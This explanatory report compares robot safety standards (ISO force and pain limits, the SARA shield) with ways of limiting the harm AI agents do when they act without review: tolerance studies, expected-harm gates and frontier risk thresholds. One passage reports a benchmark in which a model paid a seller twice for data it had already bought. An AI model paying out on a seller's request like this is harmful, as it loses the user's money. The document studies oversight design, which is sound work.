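The team then ran four commercial robots into a device that imitated a trapped hand. They skipped the higher speeds because they expected forces beyond the 500 newtons the device could take. Even at the lower speeds, the force exceeded 280 newtons in five of the eight combinations of robot and position, and the highest reading was 427 newtons.

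Using a better estimate of the robot's mass increased the collision forces. For the Franka arm, the posture-dependent mass was 2.9 kilograms, compared with 5.5 under ISO's rule, so the permitted speed rose from 0.40 to 0.55 metres per second. The measured forces were then 413 and 347 newtons. The forces were likely this high because the model assumes two masses drifting into each other, while a real robot's motors keep driving the arm until the controller detects the collision and brakes. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that engineers should not rely on the formula for trapped body parts.

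They also report that the formula is much too strict for a person's back, but their evidence is weak. In the tests that treated the back as immovable, they used the same speeds as for the hand. For the Franka arm that was 0.40 metres per second, less than half the roughly 0.95 that the formula would have allowed with ISO's values for the back, so the low forces they measured do not show that the limit is too strict.

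### Checking the finished application

Because the formula can be so inaccurate, engineers measure the forces on the finished application. The measuring device contains a force sensor, a soft pad and a spring chosen to match the body part. IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), a spreadsheet and guide from the accident insurers' research institute (formerly BGIA), provides for five springs. The softest, at 10 newtons per millimetre, matches ISO's value for the abdomen, and the stiffest, at 150, matches its value for the skull.

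Few firms own devices with all five springs, so the spreadsheet converts the limits to suit the springs they have. It starts from the energy that a body part can absorb between when the robot detects contact and when the force reaches the limit. It then gives the force at which the device's spring would have absorbed the same energy.

In an example from IFA, an engineer has set a robot to react at 50 newtons and has two measuring devices. With the stiffer one (75 newtons per millimetre), readings for the hand must not exceed 250 newtons or 205 newtons per square centimetre. With the softer one (25 newtons per millimetre), readings for the arm must not exceed 150 newtons or 145 newtons per square centimetre. These limits come from the Fraunhofer research, so they differ from those in ISO's table.

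A measuring device softer than the body part gives too low a reading. Behrens and Zimmermann assigned points on the body to a small number of springs and accepted stiffness errors of up to 25%. In the collision model, force rises with the square root of stiffness, so if the tissue is 25% stiffer than the spring, the reading is about 11% too low. IFA recommends at least two measurements, one with a hard device and one with a soft one.

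The results hold only for the motion, tool and surroundings that the engineer tested. A new program may move the arm faster or in a posture with a higher effective mass. A new gripper changes the weight and the contact area, and moving a table may create a place where the robot can trap a hand. Kirschner and colleagues therefore say that every change to the workplace requires a new check. They needed about 50 minutes to find a permitted speed for one contact point and one part of the body. With three contact points and two parts of the body, the check would take more than five hours, which they think makes these robots uneconomical for work that changes often. They suggest that engineers use maps of the forces measured at different speeds and positions to choose a starting speed close to the right one.

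### Weak robots and humanoids

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robot itself, lets manufacturers build the safety functions of the weakest robots to a lower grade of reliability. According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), these robots form a new Class I, whose moving parts weigh at most 10 kilograms and which cannot move faster than 250 millimetres per second or exert more than 50 newtons. The robot must be physically unable to exceed these values, so a stronger robot with a software limit does not qualify.

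Ferraro and colleagues write that 50 newtons is below the onset of pain everywhere on the body. That force is below every force limit in ISO's table, where the lowest is 65 newtons for the face. But it is well above many of the pain thresholds the Mainz team measured, such as the median of 15 newtons at the chewing muscle.

The cap may also fail to cover the initial impact. The standard requires measuring the greatest clamping force, which Ferraro and colleagues take to mean the force of a slow squeeze. Under ISO's rule, a robot with 10 kilograms of moving parts and no load has an effective mass of 5 kilograms. If it hit a face at 250 millimetres per second, the peak force under the speed formula would be about 105 newtons, even if the head was free to move. A robot could therefore qualify for Class I and still exceed ISO's limit for the face.

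These standards don't cover humanoid robots for the home, so a home humanoid that exceeded the pain threshold would not breach them. In November 2025, the former head of safety at Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoids, sued the company. The suit makes allegations, which are not findings, about how the force of the robots' impacts compares with the pain threshold. The case was still attracting attention in December 2026, when Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of the company's founder, Brett Adcock, listed it among the main things to know about him. The profile also says Adcock is promising robots that can work for hours in homes they have never seen.

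### SARA shield

A robot that plans its own movements is in effect always changing its program, so nobody can test every movement in advance with a spring and a sensor. Thumm and colleagues developed SARA shield, a program that checks each movement just before the robot makes it. The movements can come from a learned policy, an AI system that has learned by trial and error what to do next. The shield allows a movement only after verifying that any resulting contact would stay within an energy limit. It is the closest existing example of a check on an AI system's actions that uses limits for human contact.

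On the team's robot, the shield runs about 167 times a second. Each time, it plans a complete braking manoeuvre to follow the next small step of the proposed movement. It then calculates everywhere the robot could be during the step and the stop, and everywhere each part of the person's body could be if it moved at up to 1.6 metres per second. If the two regions do not overlap, no contact is possible and the step goes ahead.

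If they overlap, the shield checks whether the robot could trap the body part. This is possible only if the body part could be between the robot and a table, a wall or another part of the robot, the gap is narrow enough to hold it, and the robot is moving towards the other surface. The shield then compares the robot's kinetic energy with a limit for that body part, tool shape and kind of contact. If the energy is too high, the robot does not take the step and instead carries out the braking manoeuvre that the shield approved earlier, so it always has a verified way to stop. This method depends on calculating a movement's energy in advance, which has no obvious equivalent for an email or a purchase.

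For blunt contact, Thumm and colleagues took their energy limits from a late draft of the 2025 ISO standard. The limits are 0.49 joules for the hand, 1.3 for the forearm and 0.11 for the face. The forearm limit is F²/2k, where F is the doubled force limit of 320 newtons and k is the forearm's stiffness. The face limit is harder to explain, because the same formula gives only 0.028 joules with ISO's force limit of 65 newtons and its stiffness for the face. A limit of 0.11 joules corresponds to about 130 newtons, which is double the force limit, but ISO does not allow doubling for the face.

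SARA shield's limits are only partly based on pain. Those for sharp tools come mostly from tests of skin damage, for which the researchers assumed that human skin is similar to dew claws, the small claws on the side of an animal's leg. A tool with a sharp edge is limited to 0.02 joules of energy if it could trap a hand, and 0.375 joules if the hand is free. For a wedge striking a free hand, the limit is 2 joules, about four times the limit for a blunt tool. The wedge's limit is higher because it is based on skin damage while the blunt tool's is based on pain, and a wedge can presumably hurt a good deal before it damages the skin.

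To see how much the shield slows a robot, the team recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary robot. They then simulated how far the robot would have got with a routine pick-and-place movement under different safety methods. The table gives the results for a blunt tool, as a share of the robot's progress with no safety method.

| Safety method | Share of the movement completed |
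|---|---|
| Stop when a person is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact is possible | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

In a trial with a real robot and a person working beside it, SARA shield reached 93.7% and the method that stops at the last moment reached 55.9%. The team credits much of the gain to distinguishing trapped contact from free contact. That explanation makes sense for sharp tools, but the limits for blunt tools are the same for both kinds of contact. With blunt tools, the gain may come from another rule, which applies the lowest limit among several body parts when the robot could trap them together.

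The team also tested whether the robot stayed within the limits. They drove it into a measuring device five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body-part settings, and none of the 100 readings exceeded the limit. The researchers had told the system where the body part was, so this tested its energy control but not its ability to track people. To test free contact, they had the robot strike a pendulum weighing between about 1 and 6 kilograms, and the pendulum never gained more energy than the limit allowed. The pendulum test is weaker evidence because a pendulum usually takes up only part of the energy of whatever hits it.

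None of these tests used a learned policy. The claim that the shield works with one relies on earlier research by Thumm and Althoff, who built a similar shield for robots trained by trial and error. That earlier shield stopped the robot before any contact. The claim is still plausible, because the newer shield checks every proposed step in the same way, regardless of its source.

The safety guarantee also depends on several assumptions about the people nearby. The system must measure where they are, within a known error, and someone must tell it if a person is unusually large. The guarantee also assumes that people do not actively move into a painful collision. This assumption is necessary however low the robot's speed limit is. According to the speed formula, a forearm that swings at 1.6 metres per second into a stationary robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms meets a force of about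 413 newtons, well above the 320 newtons that ISO allows for a brief blow.

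## The case for measuring what people will tolerate from AI agents

Researchers set pain limits for collaborative robots by exposing volunteers to a slowly rising load, recording when each one objected and picking a percentile of the results. This method depends much less on physics than the formulas that turn a pain limit into a speed limit, which apply only to collisions. In principle, researchers could use the same method for losses that an AI agent causes.

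Nobody seems to have proposed this whole procedure for AI agents. Several authors have proposed parts of it, but the argument connecting them is an inference from the robot standards.

### The argument from robots

An agent acting without approval will sometimes do harm. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, note that a shopping agent that always buys risks overstepping its authority, while one that always asks hands the work back to the user. Somebody has to choose a default between these extremes. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of people who use the open-source agent OpenClaw, recommends that agents ship with a spending ceiling that the user can adjust but the agent cannot exceed. Whoever ships the agent must then set the initial ceiling, and a figure based on what users can accept is easier to defend than a guess.

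To measure what users will tolerate, researchers need a harm that is mild enough to study safely and clear enough for people to report. The onset of pain meets both conditions. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent may be the point where a user wishes the agent had asked first.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this reaction "delegation regret". They watched 20 students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, including writing and sending an email to a professor. On average, the students rated the success of the email task at 3.70 out of 5, but their wish that the agent would ask before acting at 4.65. That wish averaged between 2.40 and 2.85 on the other four tasks. *Assistant or Actor?* uses the finding to argue for previews and confirmation steps. Treating regret as the equivalent of pain onset is an inference.

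Researchers would also have to measure each kind of loss separately, as the Mainz team did with each point on the body. There is some evidence that tolerance for one kind of loss does not carry over to another. Shimizu and co-authors had fifteen people judge whether a shopping agent should buy an item automatically, confirm first or not buy it. A simple program trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted that person's other answers with a median score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. But what it learned about someone's clothes shopping did not transfer to hotel bookings.

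A committee should publish its numbers together with the data behind them. The Fraunhofer and Korean teams could question the Mainz pressures only because the Mainz team had published its methods and results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly called on one AI developer to state the most risk it would accept in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity, after scoring the company's safety policy at 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The company would then be publishing limits it had chosen itself rather than measured.

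The last step is to revise the limits as data improve, which the robot standards have done poorly. Zanella and colleagues regard the later pain studies as an advance on ISO's worst-case figures, yet ISO repeated the old figures in 2025. A software company could change an agent's limits overnight, which would make it easier to correct a bad limit but also to loosen a good one for commercial reasons.

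### An invented tolerance study

This example study and all its numbers are invented. Researchers recruit 200 adults and describe a mistake by an AI agent to each one. In the money scenario, the agent has bought the wrong thing and the shop will not give a refund. The loss starts at $1 and rises in steps to $500. At each step, the volunteers say whether they would have wanted the agent to ask first, and the researchers stop at the first "yes". To check whether starting low affects the answers, the researchers start half the volunteers at $500 and work down.

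The researchers then repeat the procedure for hours of work lost, private records disclosed to a stranger and mistaken messages sent in the volunteer's name. The table shows how large a loss must be for a given share of the volunteers to wish the agent had asked first.

| Kind of loss (invented data) | A quarter want to be asked | Half want to be asked | Three quarters want to be asked |
|---|---|---|---|
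| Money | $10 | $30 | $90 |
| Hours of work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Private records disclosed | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mistaken messages sent | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The researchers fit the same kind of curve for money that the Fraunhofer team used for pain, but leave out the term for sex. With a general level (b₀) of 3.4 and a spread (a) of 1, the curve gives the three amounts in the table.

A committee that copied ISO's choice of the 75th percentile would set the limit at $90, even though three quarters of the volunteers would want the agent to ask about smaller losses. To satisfy three quarters of people, the committee would instead use the 25th percentile, which is $10. With 200 volunteers, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about $7 to $14.

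A limit on losses is not yet a limit on spending, just as a limit on force is not yet a limit on speed. The committee needs to know what share of the price the user would lose if the purchase turned out to be a mistake:

spending limit = loss limit / share of the price at risk

If the shop accepts no returns, the whole price is at risk, so the agent may spend up to $10 without asking. If the user can return the item for a fee of 20% of the price, the agent may spend up to $10 / 0.2, or $50, because only the fee is at risk. Similarly, the same force limit allows a robot different speeds depending on whether a person's arm is trapped or free. The spending limit doesn't depend on how likely a mistake is. ISO's speed formula likewise assumes that the collision happens.

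The share at risk can also depend on the agent. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), which tested how AI models handle payments, found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times a seller asked it to pay again for data it had already bought, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times. A model that pays twice for an unwanted, non-refundable item loses 200% of the price, so its spending limit under the invented rule would be $5. The benchmark recommends setting each model's spending authority by its measured performance and checking receipts and prices before payment. Such tests measure the agent and not the people it serves, so they could complement a tolerance study but not replace it, just as robot makers need both kinds of measurement.

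For records and messages, a quarter of the volunteers wanted the agent to ask first rather than risk even one mistake. A limit set at the 25th percentile would therefore be zero, and the agent would have to ask before every disclosure and every message. The study would have produced a rule about kinds of action instead of the number its designers set out to find. It would also have covered only the sender's tolerance, whereas Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, found incidents in which harm reached people who had never used the agent.

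### What researchers have measured so far

No published study seems to have asked people how large a loss they would accept from an AI agent, in dollars or any other unit. The closest evidence is about what people would delegate to an agent, when they like to check its work and how much they would let it spend.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and each person answered questions about one randomly chosen scenario per area. The main question was how much of the task the person would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

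The averages were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). About 32% of answers on mental health were "none", compared with 10% on travel. These differences support measuring each area separately. But the areas were broad. Within travel, for example, booking a flight and planning a commute may call for quite different limits.

Many people wanted the agent to do most of the work and leave the important decisions to them. One wrote that it should act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". A tolerance study would try to define "major" numerically. Only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say, which is less than one might expect from the survey's emphasis on human control.

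The survey asked how much people would pay to have a task automated. The median was $10 for a one-time service, 29% of answers were $0 and the highest was $200,000. A designer can learn little from such prices about how large a mistake the buyer would forgive. The highest answer also suggests that a tolerance study should have people choose from fixed steps, because some will enter implausible numbers if they can type their own.

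In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied when an agent should stop and let the user check its work. If the user checks only at the end, an early mistake may spoil everything after it, but checking after every step takes too much time. The team built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimize the expected total time. It uses the chance of an error at each step and the time people need to confirm a result, find a mistake and wait while the agent redoes the work.

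One of the tasks was an online shopping list with eight steps of 20 seconds each. If the agent makes a mistake in the first step and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. If the user checks after the second step, the agent has to redo only two steps, which takes 40 seconds.

In the experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every type of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 seconds to 228.86, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when the error came late.

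The saving would probably be smaller with today's agents. The comparison covers 144 pairs of runs, all of which seem to have contained a planted error. In a run without errors, extra checks only add time. The team chose its checkpoints for agents that finish about one task in three without a mistake, whereas the three best models in *Agent Money Benchmark* each passed 79 of 80 payment tasks. The preference for checkpoints may be more durable, although the experiment did not give people the option of checking every step or the option of checking none.

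The model's main gap as a basis for a harm limit is that it counts only time. An email to the wrong person counts for no more than any other step the agent has to redo. Zhou and co-authors acknowledge this and suggest adding money, emotional burden and risk, as well as compulsory checks before high-stakes actions. Even with those additions, the model would calculate expected losses rather than measure what people will tolerate.

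Commercial surveys come closest to showing, in dollars, how people's limits for AI agents vary. In *77% use AI to shop. Few trust it to spend*, Martin (2026) reports how much 1,009 US consumers would trust an AI agent to spend if they told it to buy an item as soon as the item became available. About 31% would allow nothing, 17% would set a cap of $20, 21% a cap of $50, and 12% would allow more than $100. The remaining 19% presumably chose $100.

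These answers concern authorised spending, not acceptable loss, and a $50 purchase that the user wanted is not a loss. Still, they show what could happen if the invented procedure were applied to real people. The median cap is $50 and the 75th percentile is $100, but the 25th percentile is $0, because nearly a third of people would allow no spending. A committee that wanted to satisfy three quarters of people would have to make the agent ask about every purchase. The researchers would also have to report the people who would allow no spending separately, because a curve of the Fraunhofer type never reaches zero and so could not describe them.

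Other surveys differ on how many people refuse outright. Business Wire published figures from a Visa report in which 60% of Americans would not let AI spend any amount without approval. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 US consumers in which 69% would let AI buy something without approving the individual purchase, so at most 31% would refuse. Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap, so the wording could determine whether a limit based on such questions is zero or well above zero.

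The surveys' results are closer for people who are keen on the technology. In a survey of 1,000 Americans by YouGov and Visa, 19% of those likely to use a shopping agent would let it spend more than $100 without authorisation. In Martin's survey, the figure was 21% among people who shop with AI every week. YouGov also found a difference between men and women, as the Fraunhofer team had for pain on much of the body. Among likely users, 25% of men and 12% of women would allow more than $100, so a limit for a mixed group would again suit men better than women.

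### Whether a stated tolerance is a felt harm

Volunteers who only read about a $50 loss may misjudge how it would feel, whereas the volunteers in Mainz pressed the button because something hurt.

What people say about AI agents does not always match how they react later. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who wrote rules for a simulated agent chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that it asked about, including a $25 airport lounge pass. This suggests that people tolerate more than they say. But in the OpenClaw study, one student who had told the agent to send an email once it was written still felt afterwards that it should have waited for someone to review it, which suggests the opposite. Because the mismatch seems to go both ways, a committee could not fix it by adding a standard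 correction to people's answers.

One reply is that pain onset is subjective too. No instrument can detect it, and the measured threshold depends on how much pain researchers tell subjects to wait for before reporting it. The Mainz study and one of the Korean studies gave different instructions on this. Committees have still turned subjects' reports into limits that engineers can use.

This reply deals with only half of the objection. The Mainz reports were subjective, but they described a sensation the person was having at that moment. The answers in the invented study are both subjective and hypothetical.

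To measure tolerance, researchers could make some of the losses real. They could give each volunteer $100 to keep, let an agent make purchases with it, and deduct the cost of its mistakes until the volunteer asks to approve the next purchase. They could also have an agent delete an hour of the volunteer's work. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which people bid for an AI tool after seeing it make mistakes. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The bids show how much less people valued the tool as it made more errors, but not how large an error they would accept.

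A study that imposed real losses might overestimate tolerance, because people may care less about $100 that a researcher has just given them than about their own savings. Ethics boards are also unlikely to let researchers leak volunteers' medical records or send embarrassing messages to their employers. Researchers could therefore measure felt harm for money and working time, at least on a small scale, but for privacy and reputation they would have to rely on what people say.

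People also have to notice a loss before they can report it. Pain is hard to miss, but people may not find out for years that their records were disclosed. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents let them down. The failures that users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Researchers in a laboratory can tell volunteers what has happened, but a committee that relied on users' complaints to revise its limits would hear too little about the worst failures.

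### Whether tolerance stays the same

Tolerance may also change as people get used to an agent. In the survey by Wheeler and co-authors, trust in the AI agent was strongly linked to how much of a task people would hand over. After adjustment for other factors, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with almost half a point more automation. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted to automate more of it. In Martin's survey, 67% of people who shopped with AI monthly would cap its spending at $50 or less, compared with 52% of weekly users.

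None of this proves that habit raises tolerance, because people who were more trusting to begin with may simply use AI more. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out. But there are other signs that tolerance is not fixed. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched an agent more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or short of time they were.

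What people will tolerate from an agent also depends on how much it benefits them. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), based on interviews, found that even serious errors did little to change how people used AI if they felt it let them do more. One medical student laughed off a chatbot's mistake about investments, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." The pain tests didn't have this complication because the plunger did nothing useful for the person it pressed. A tolerance study would have to describe the agent's benefits to every volunteer in the same way, and its limits might not hold for agents much more or less useful than the one described.

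Pain thresholds may depend on experience too. They were higher among the metalworkers in Mainz, yet ISO set no higher limits for metalworkers. A committee setting limits for AI agents could likewise measure tolerance under fixed conditions, record how much experience each volunteer has, and base the limit on people who are new to agents. Unlike workers beside robots, experienced users of agents could choose a higher limit for themselves.

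Revising the limits would be harder. Suppose people come to trust an agent because nothing has gone wrong, and the next survey finds that they would accept a loss of $200 where they once accepted $10. A committee that followed the data would raise the limit, even though a $200 loss would be no easier to afford. In the robot standards, the force limits come from research on injuries, so a change in people's attitudes to pain would not affect them. A committee for AI agents could similarly add a second limit based on the damage a loss does, such as the amount that would leave a low-income household unable to pay its rent.

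## The case for calculating limits from expected harm

Researchers can raise the price of a mistaken purchase until a volunteer objects, but they cannot test an attack on a hospital's computers this way. Such attacks are also too rare for a committee to learn much from complaints. People who hold the second view conclude that designers have to model how an AI system could cause such harms, estimate how likely they are and how much damage would follow, and cap the expected harm.

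Other industries already limit risk in roughly this way (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats the risk that a plant kills a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Nobody could have found these numbers by testing volunteers. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so engineers must estimate the risk, for example by working backwards from a crash to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

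Koessler and her co-authors want the companies that build the most capable AI models to adopt similar "risk thresholds", which would limit the likelihood and severity of harm that a company may accept when it trains or releases a model. Most of these companies instead use capability thresholds, which require them to add safeguards once a model has certain abilities. Abilities are only a rough guide to harm, whereas a risk threshold limits harm directly and can measure different dangers in the same unit. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

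However, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and not to settle decisions by themselves, because they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable. This is a weaker proposal than a rule that blocks every action above a certain expected harm, though they would give the estimates more weight if they improved.

### Six steps from a scenario to a number

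Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to produce such estimates. Most of the team works at SaferAI, an organisation concerned with AI risk management. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a few representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method. For cyberattacks, the team's categories allow 560 combinations, far too many to model.
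2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI.
4. Pick tests that indicate how capable an AI model is.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could pass tests of a given difficulty.
6. Have a computer repeatedly draw values from the experts' ranges and combine them into a spread of possible totals.

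The result is a statement such as "there is a 10% chance that the damage exceeds $1 billion a year".

The fifth step takes the most work. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range, then discuss their answers and revise them. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field in question, so the team also tried having a language model simulate five cybersecurity experts. An AI agent can't wait a month for approval of each action, so a gate that used this method would need estimates that experts had prepared in advance for whole classes of action.

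### A dollar estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply this approach to the release of AI models. They want a minimum threshold that all companies share, because the companies' own thresholds differ so much that outsiders can hardly compare them. For each kind of attack, they use the formula

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from one success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI and add up the differences.

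The paper starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It treats the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. It then divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimates how many attempts a capable AI model would add to each if anyone could use the model through a public online service. The table shows five of the ten.

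| Kind of attack | Extra attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email scams | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Attacks through a software supplier | 35 | 1% | $500 million | $175 million |
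| National-scale compromise | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $2.4 million |

All ten kinds together add $67.9 billion a year. This total covers only the extra attempts and leaves out any help the model gives existing attackers. For phishing, the assumed baseline without AI is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed. If those attackers also used the model and also succeeded 12% of the time, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

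The 60% in the third row comes from a test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten runs. The authors use the same figure for data theft from large companies, but the other success rates are their own estimates. They also estimated the third-row rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, and got 8.4%, about a seventh of the test result. They do not resolve the discrepancy.

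The harm also depends on who can use the model, so the calculation includes a factor for each way of releasing it. If anyone can download and modify the model, the figure doubles to $135.8 billion. It falls to $39.3 billion for a public service with safety filters, $0.32 billion if only vetted customers have access, and less than $0.01 billion if the model stays inside the company. Limiting an agent's permissions could have a similar effect, since a mistaken deletion does less damage if the agent can reach only one folder.

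### The statutory figures

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion a year. To get below that, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 divided by 67.9). The $1 billion figure comes from two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They describe these laws as requiring companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning risks of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

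The two thresholds in that definition are hard to convert into each other. If 50 casualties and $1 billion were equally bad, one casualty would be worth $20 million, which lawmakers may not have intended. The definition also gives the size of a catastrophe without an acceptable probability, so it does not cap expected harm.

The $1 billion in California's law also refers to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small losses. The $19.2 billion for phishing consists of 1.92 million successful attacks at $10,000 each, none of which is close to a catastrophe. The paper acknowledges this mismatch and uses the $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

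They propose a threshold based on a model's capability rather than a dollar figure. A company would have to add safeguards once its model could complete the whole simulated attack at a fixed computing budget, and they say this rule would stand even if the harm estimates changed. Those estimates would be a poor trigger because the total would still be $49.9 billion for a model that never completed the attack. Nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, common malware, email scams and ransomware against small firms.

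The rule also requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering it. But with the type of interval used, a single success always meets this requirement. For example, one completion in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%.

### Why biological weapons got no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but count casualties instead of dollars, and they do not fill in the values. Cyberattacks happen every day, so researchers can check estimates against records of breaches and losses. But there have been almost no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so nobody has observed the chance of success from start to finish, and the harm per success is hypothetical.

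The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. AI models have so far helped most with the stages that depend on information. This help has limited effect while the physical stages remain hard, because improving a stage that already succeeds half the time can at most double the overall chance of success. This protection may weaken as laboratory automation makes the physical stages easier.

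To estimate the change, researchers would need a test that covers every stage, that companies other than its inventor accept and that current models have not already mastered. No such test appears to exist. The closest is a series of Anthropic trials comparing how well people write laboratory protocols with and without a model. People scored 1.82 times as high with a model from May 2025 as without one, and 1.97 times as high with one from November 2025, but Anthropic judged the next model slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences between models may be noise.

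The authors deserve credit for not making up a number. But the argument for modelling began with harms that are too rare and severe to test, most clearly biological attacks, and the rarer a harm is, the less evidence there is to build a model from. For the third danger they considered, AI that speeds up AI research, the authors gave up on calculating expected harm and proposed a limit on the pace of progress.

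### The rule for a single action

A company releases a model only a few times a year, while an agent may act hundreds of times a day. For a single action, the same reasoning leads to a simple rule. If p is the chance of harm, L is the size of the loss and c is the cost of having a person review the action, the gate should let the action run unreviewed when

p × L < c

The cost of review now supplies the ceiling, so nobody has to choose a figure such as $10.

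Suppose an agent is about to pay $400 to a new supplier, and there is a 2% chance that the account number is wrong and the money is lost. The expected harm is $8. Checking the number takes the user six minutes, which at $30 an hour costs $3, so the agent should ask the user to check it. If the chance of a mistake were 0.5%, the expected harm would be $2 and the agent should go ahead. The expected harm equals the cost of checking when the chance of a mistake is 0.75%.

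Reviewers also miss mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns software that reads financial documents, allows for this. If r is the chance that an error remains after review, review is worth its cost only when

c + r × L < p × L

In the example, if the user catches half of all mistakes, a 1% chance of error remains. The $3 review plus $4 of remaining expected harm comes to $7, which is less than the $8 of expected harm without review. If the user catches only a quarter of mistakes, the total is $9, so the review is not worthwhile.

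The quality of human review can matter more than the agent's performance. *READY or Not* (2026) tested 496 combinations of a reliability target and a policy for sending an agent's cases to people. With an assumed success rate of 80% for human review, 318 combinations qualified. At 85%, 472 did, using the same data on the agent.

The cost of review also varies. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), it includes the delay to everything else waiting for the reviewer, so riskier work should go ahead without review when the reviewer is busy. If a long queue raised the cost in the payment example from $3 to $9, the agent should pay without asking, even though the payment is no safer than before. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) adds that reviewers become less reliable as requests pile up. Requesting review too often can therefore make the reviews worse.

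### When mistakes spread

The simple rule treats each action separately, but an unreviewed mistake may feed into later actions. An agent that records a wrong account number, for instance, may use it for every later payment. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, include this effect in a model of how much an organisation should leave to an agent. Their optimum follows from this average cost per action:

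T(a) = (1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that run unreviewed, c is the cost of one review, h is the expected harm of one unreviewed action on its own, and β describes how strongly mistakes spread. The first term is the cost of reviews, and the second is the harm from unreviewed actions. This harm grows faster than the share of unreviewed actions because each one makes the others more dangerous.

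If β is zero, the best policy is the simple rule, under which either every action runs unreviewed or none does. Otherwise, setting the slope of T to zero gives the best share:

a = (c/h − 1) / 2β

If the result is above 1, every action should run without review, and if it is below 0, every action should be reviewed. The table uses β = 1.5, as the book does, and an invented review cost of $3. Reviewing everything would always cost $3 per action.

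| Expected harm of one unreviewed action | Best share to leave unreviewed | Average cost at that share | Average cost with no reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.75 | 100% | $1.88 | $1.88 |
| $1.00 | 67% | $2.33 | $2.50 |
| $2.40 | 8% | $2.98 | $6.00 |
| $3.00 | 0% | $3.00 | $7.50 |

In the third row, the simple rule would let every action run because $2.40 is less than $3, and this would cost twice as much as the best policy. In the second row, the difference is only 17 cents. The book gives 78% instead of the 67% in this table, but 78% is the answer when harm is 0.30 times the review cost, not one third of it. This error would cost an organisation about 2 cents per action.

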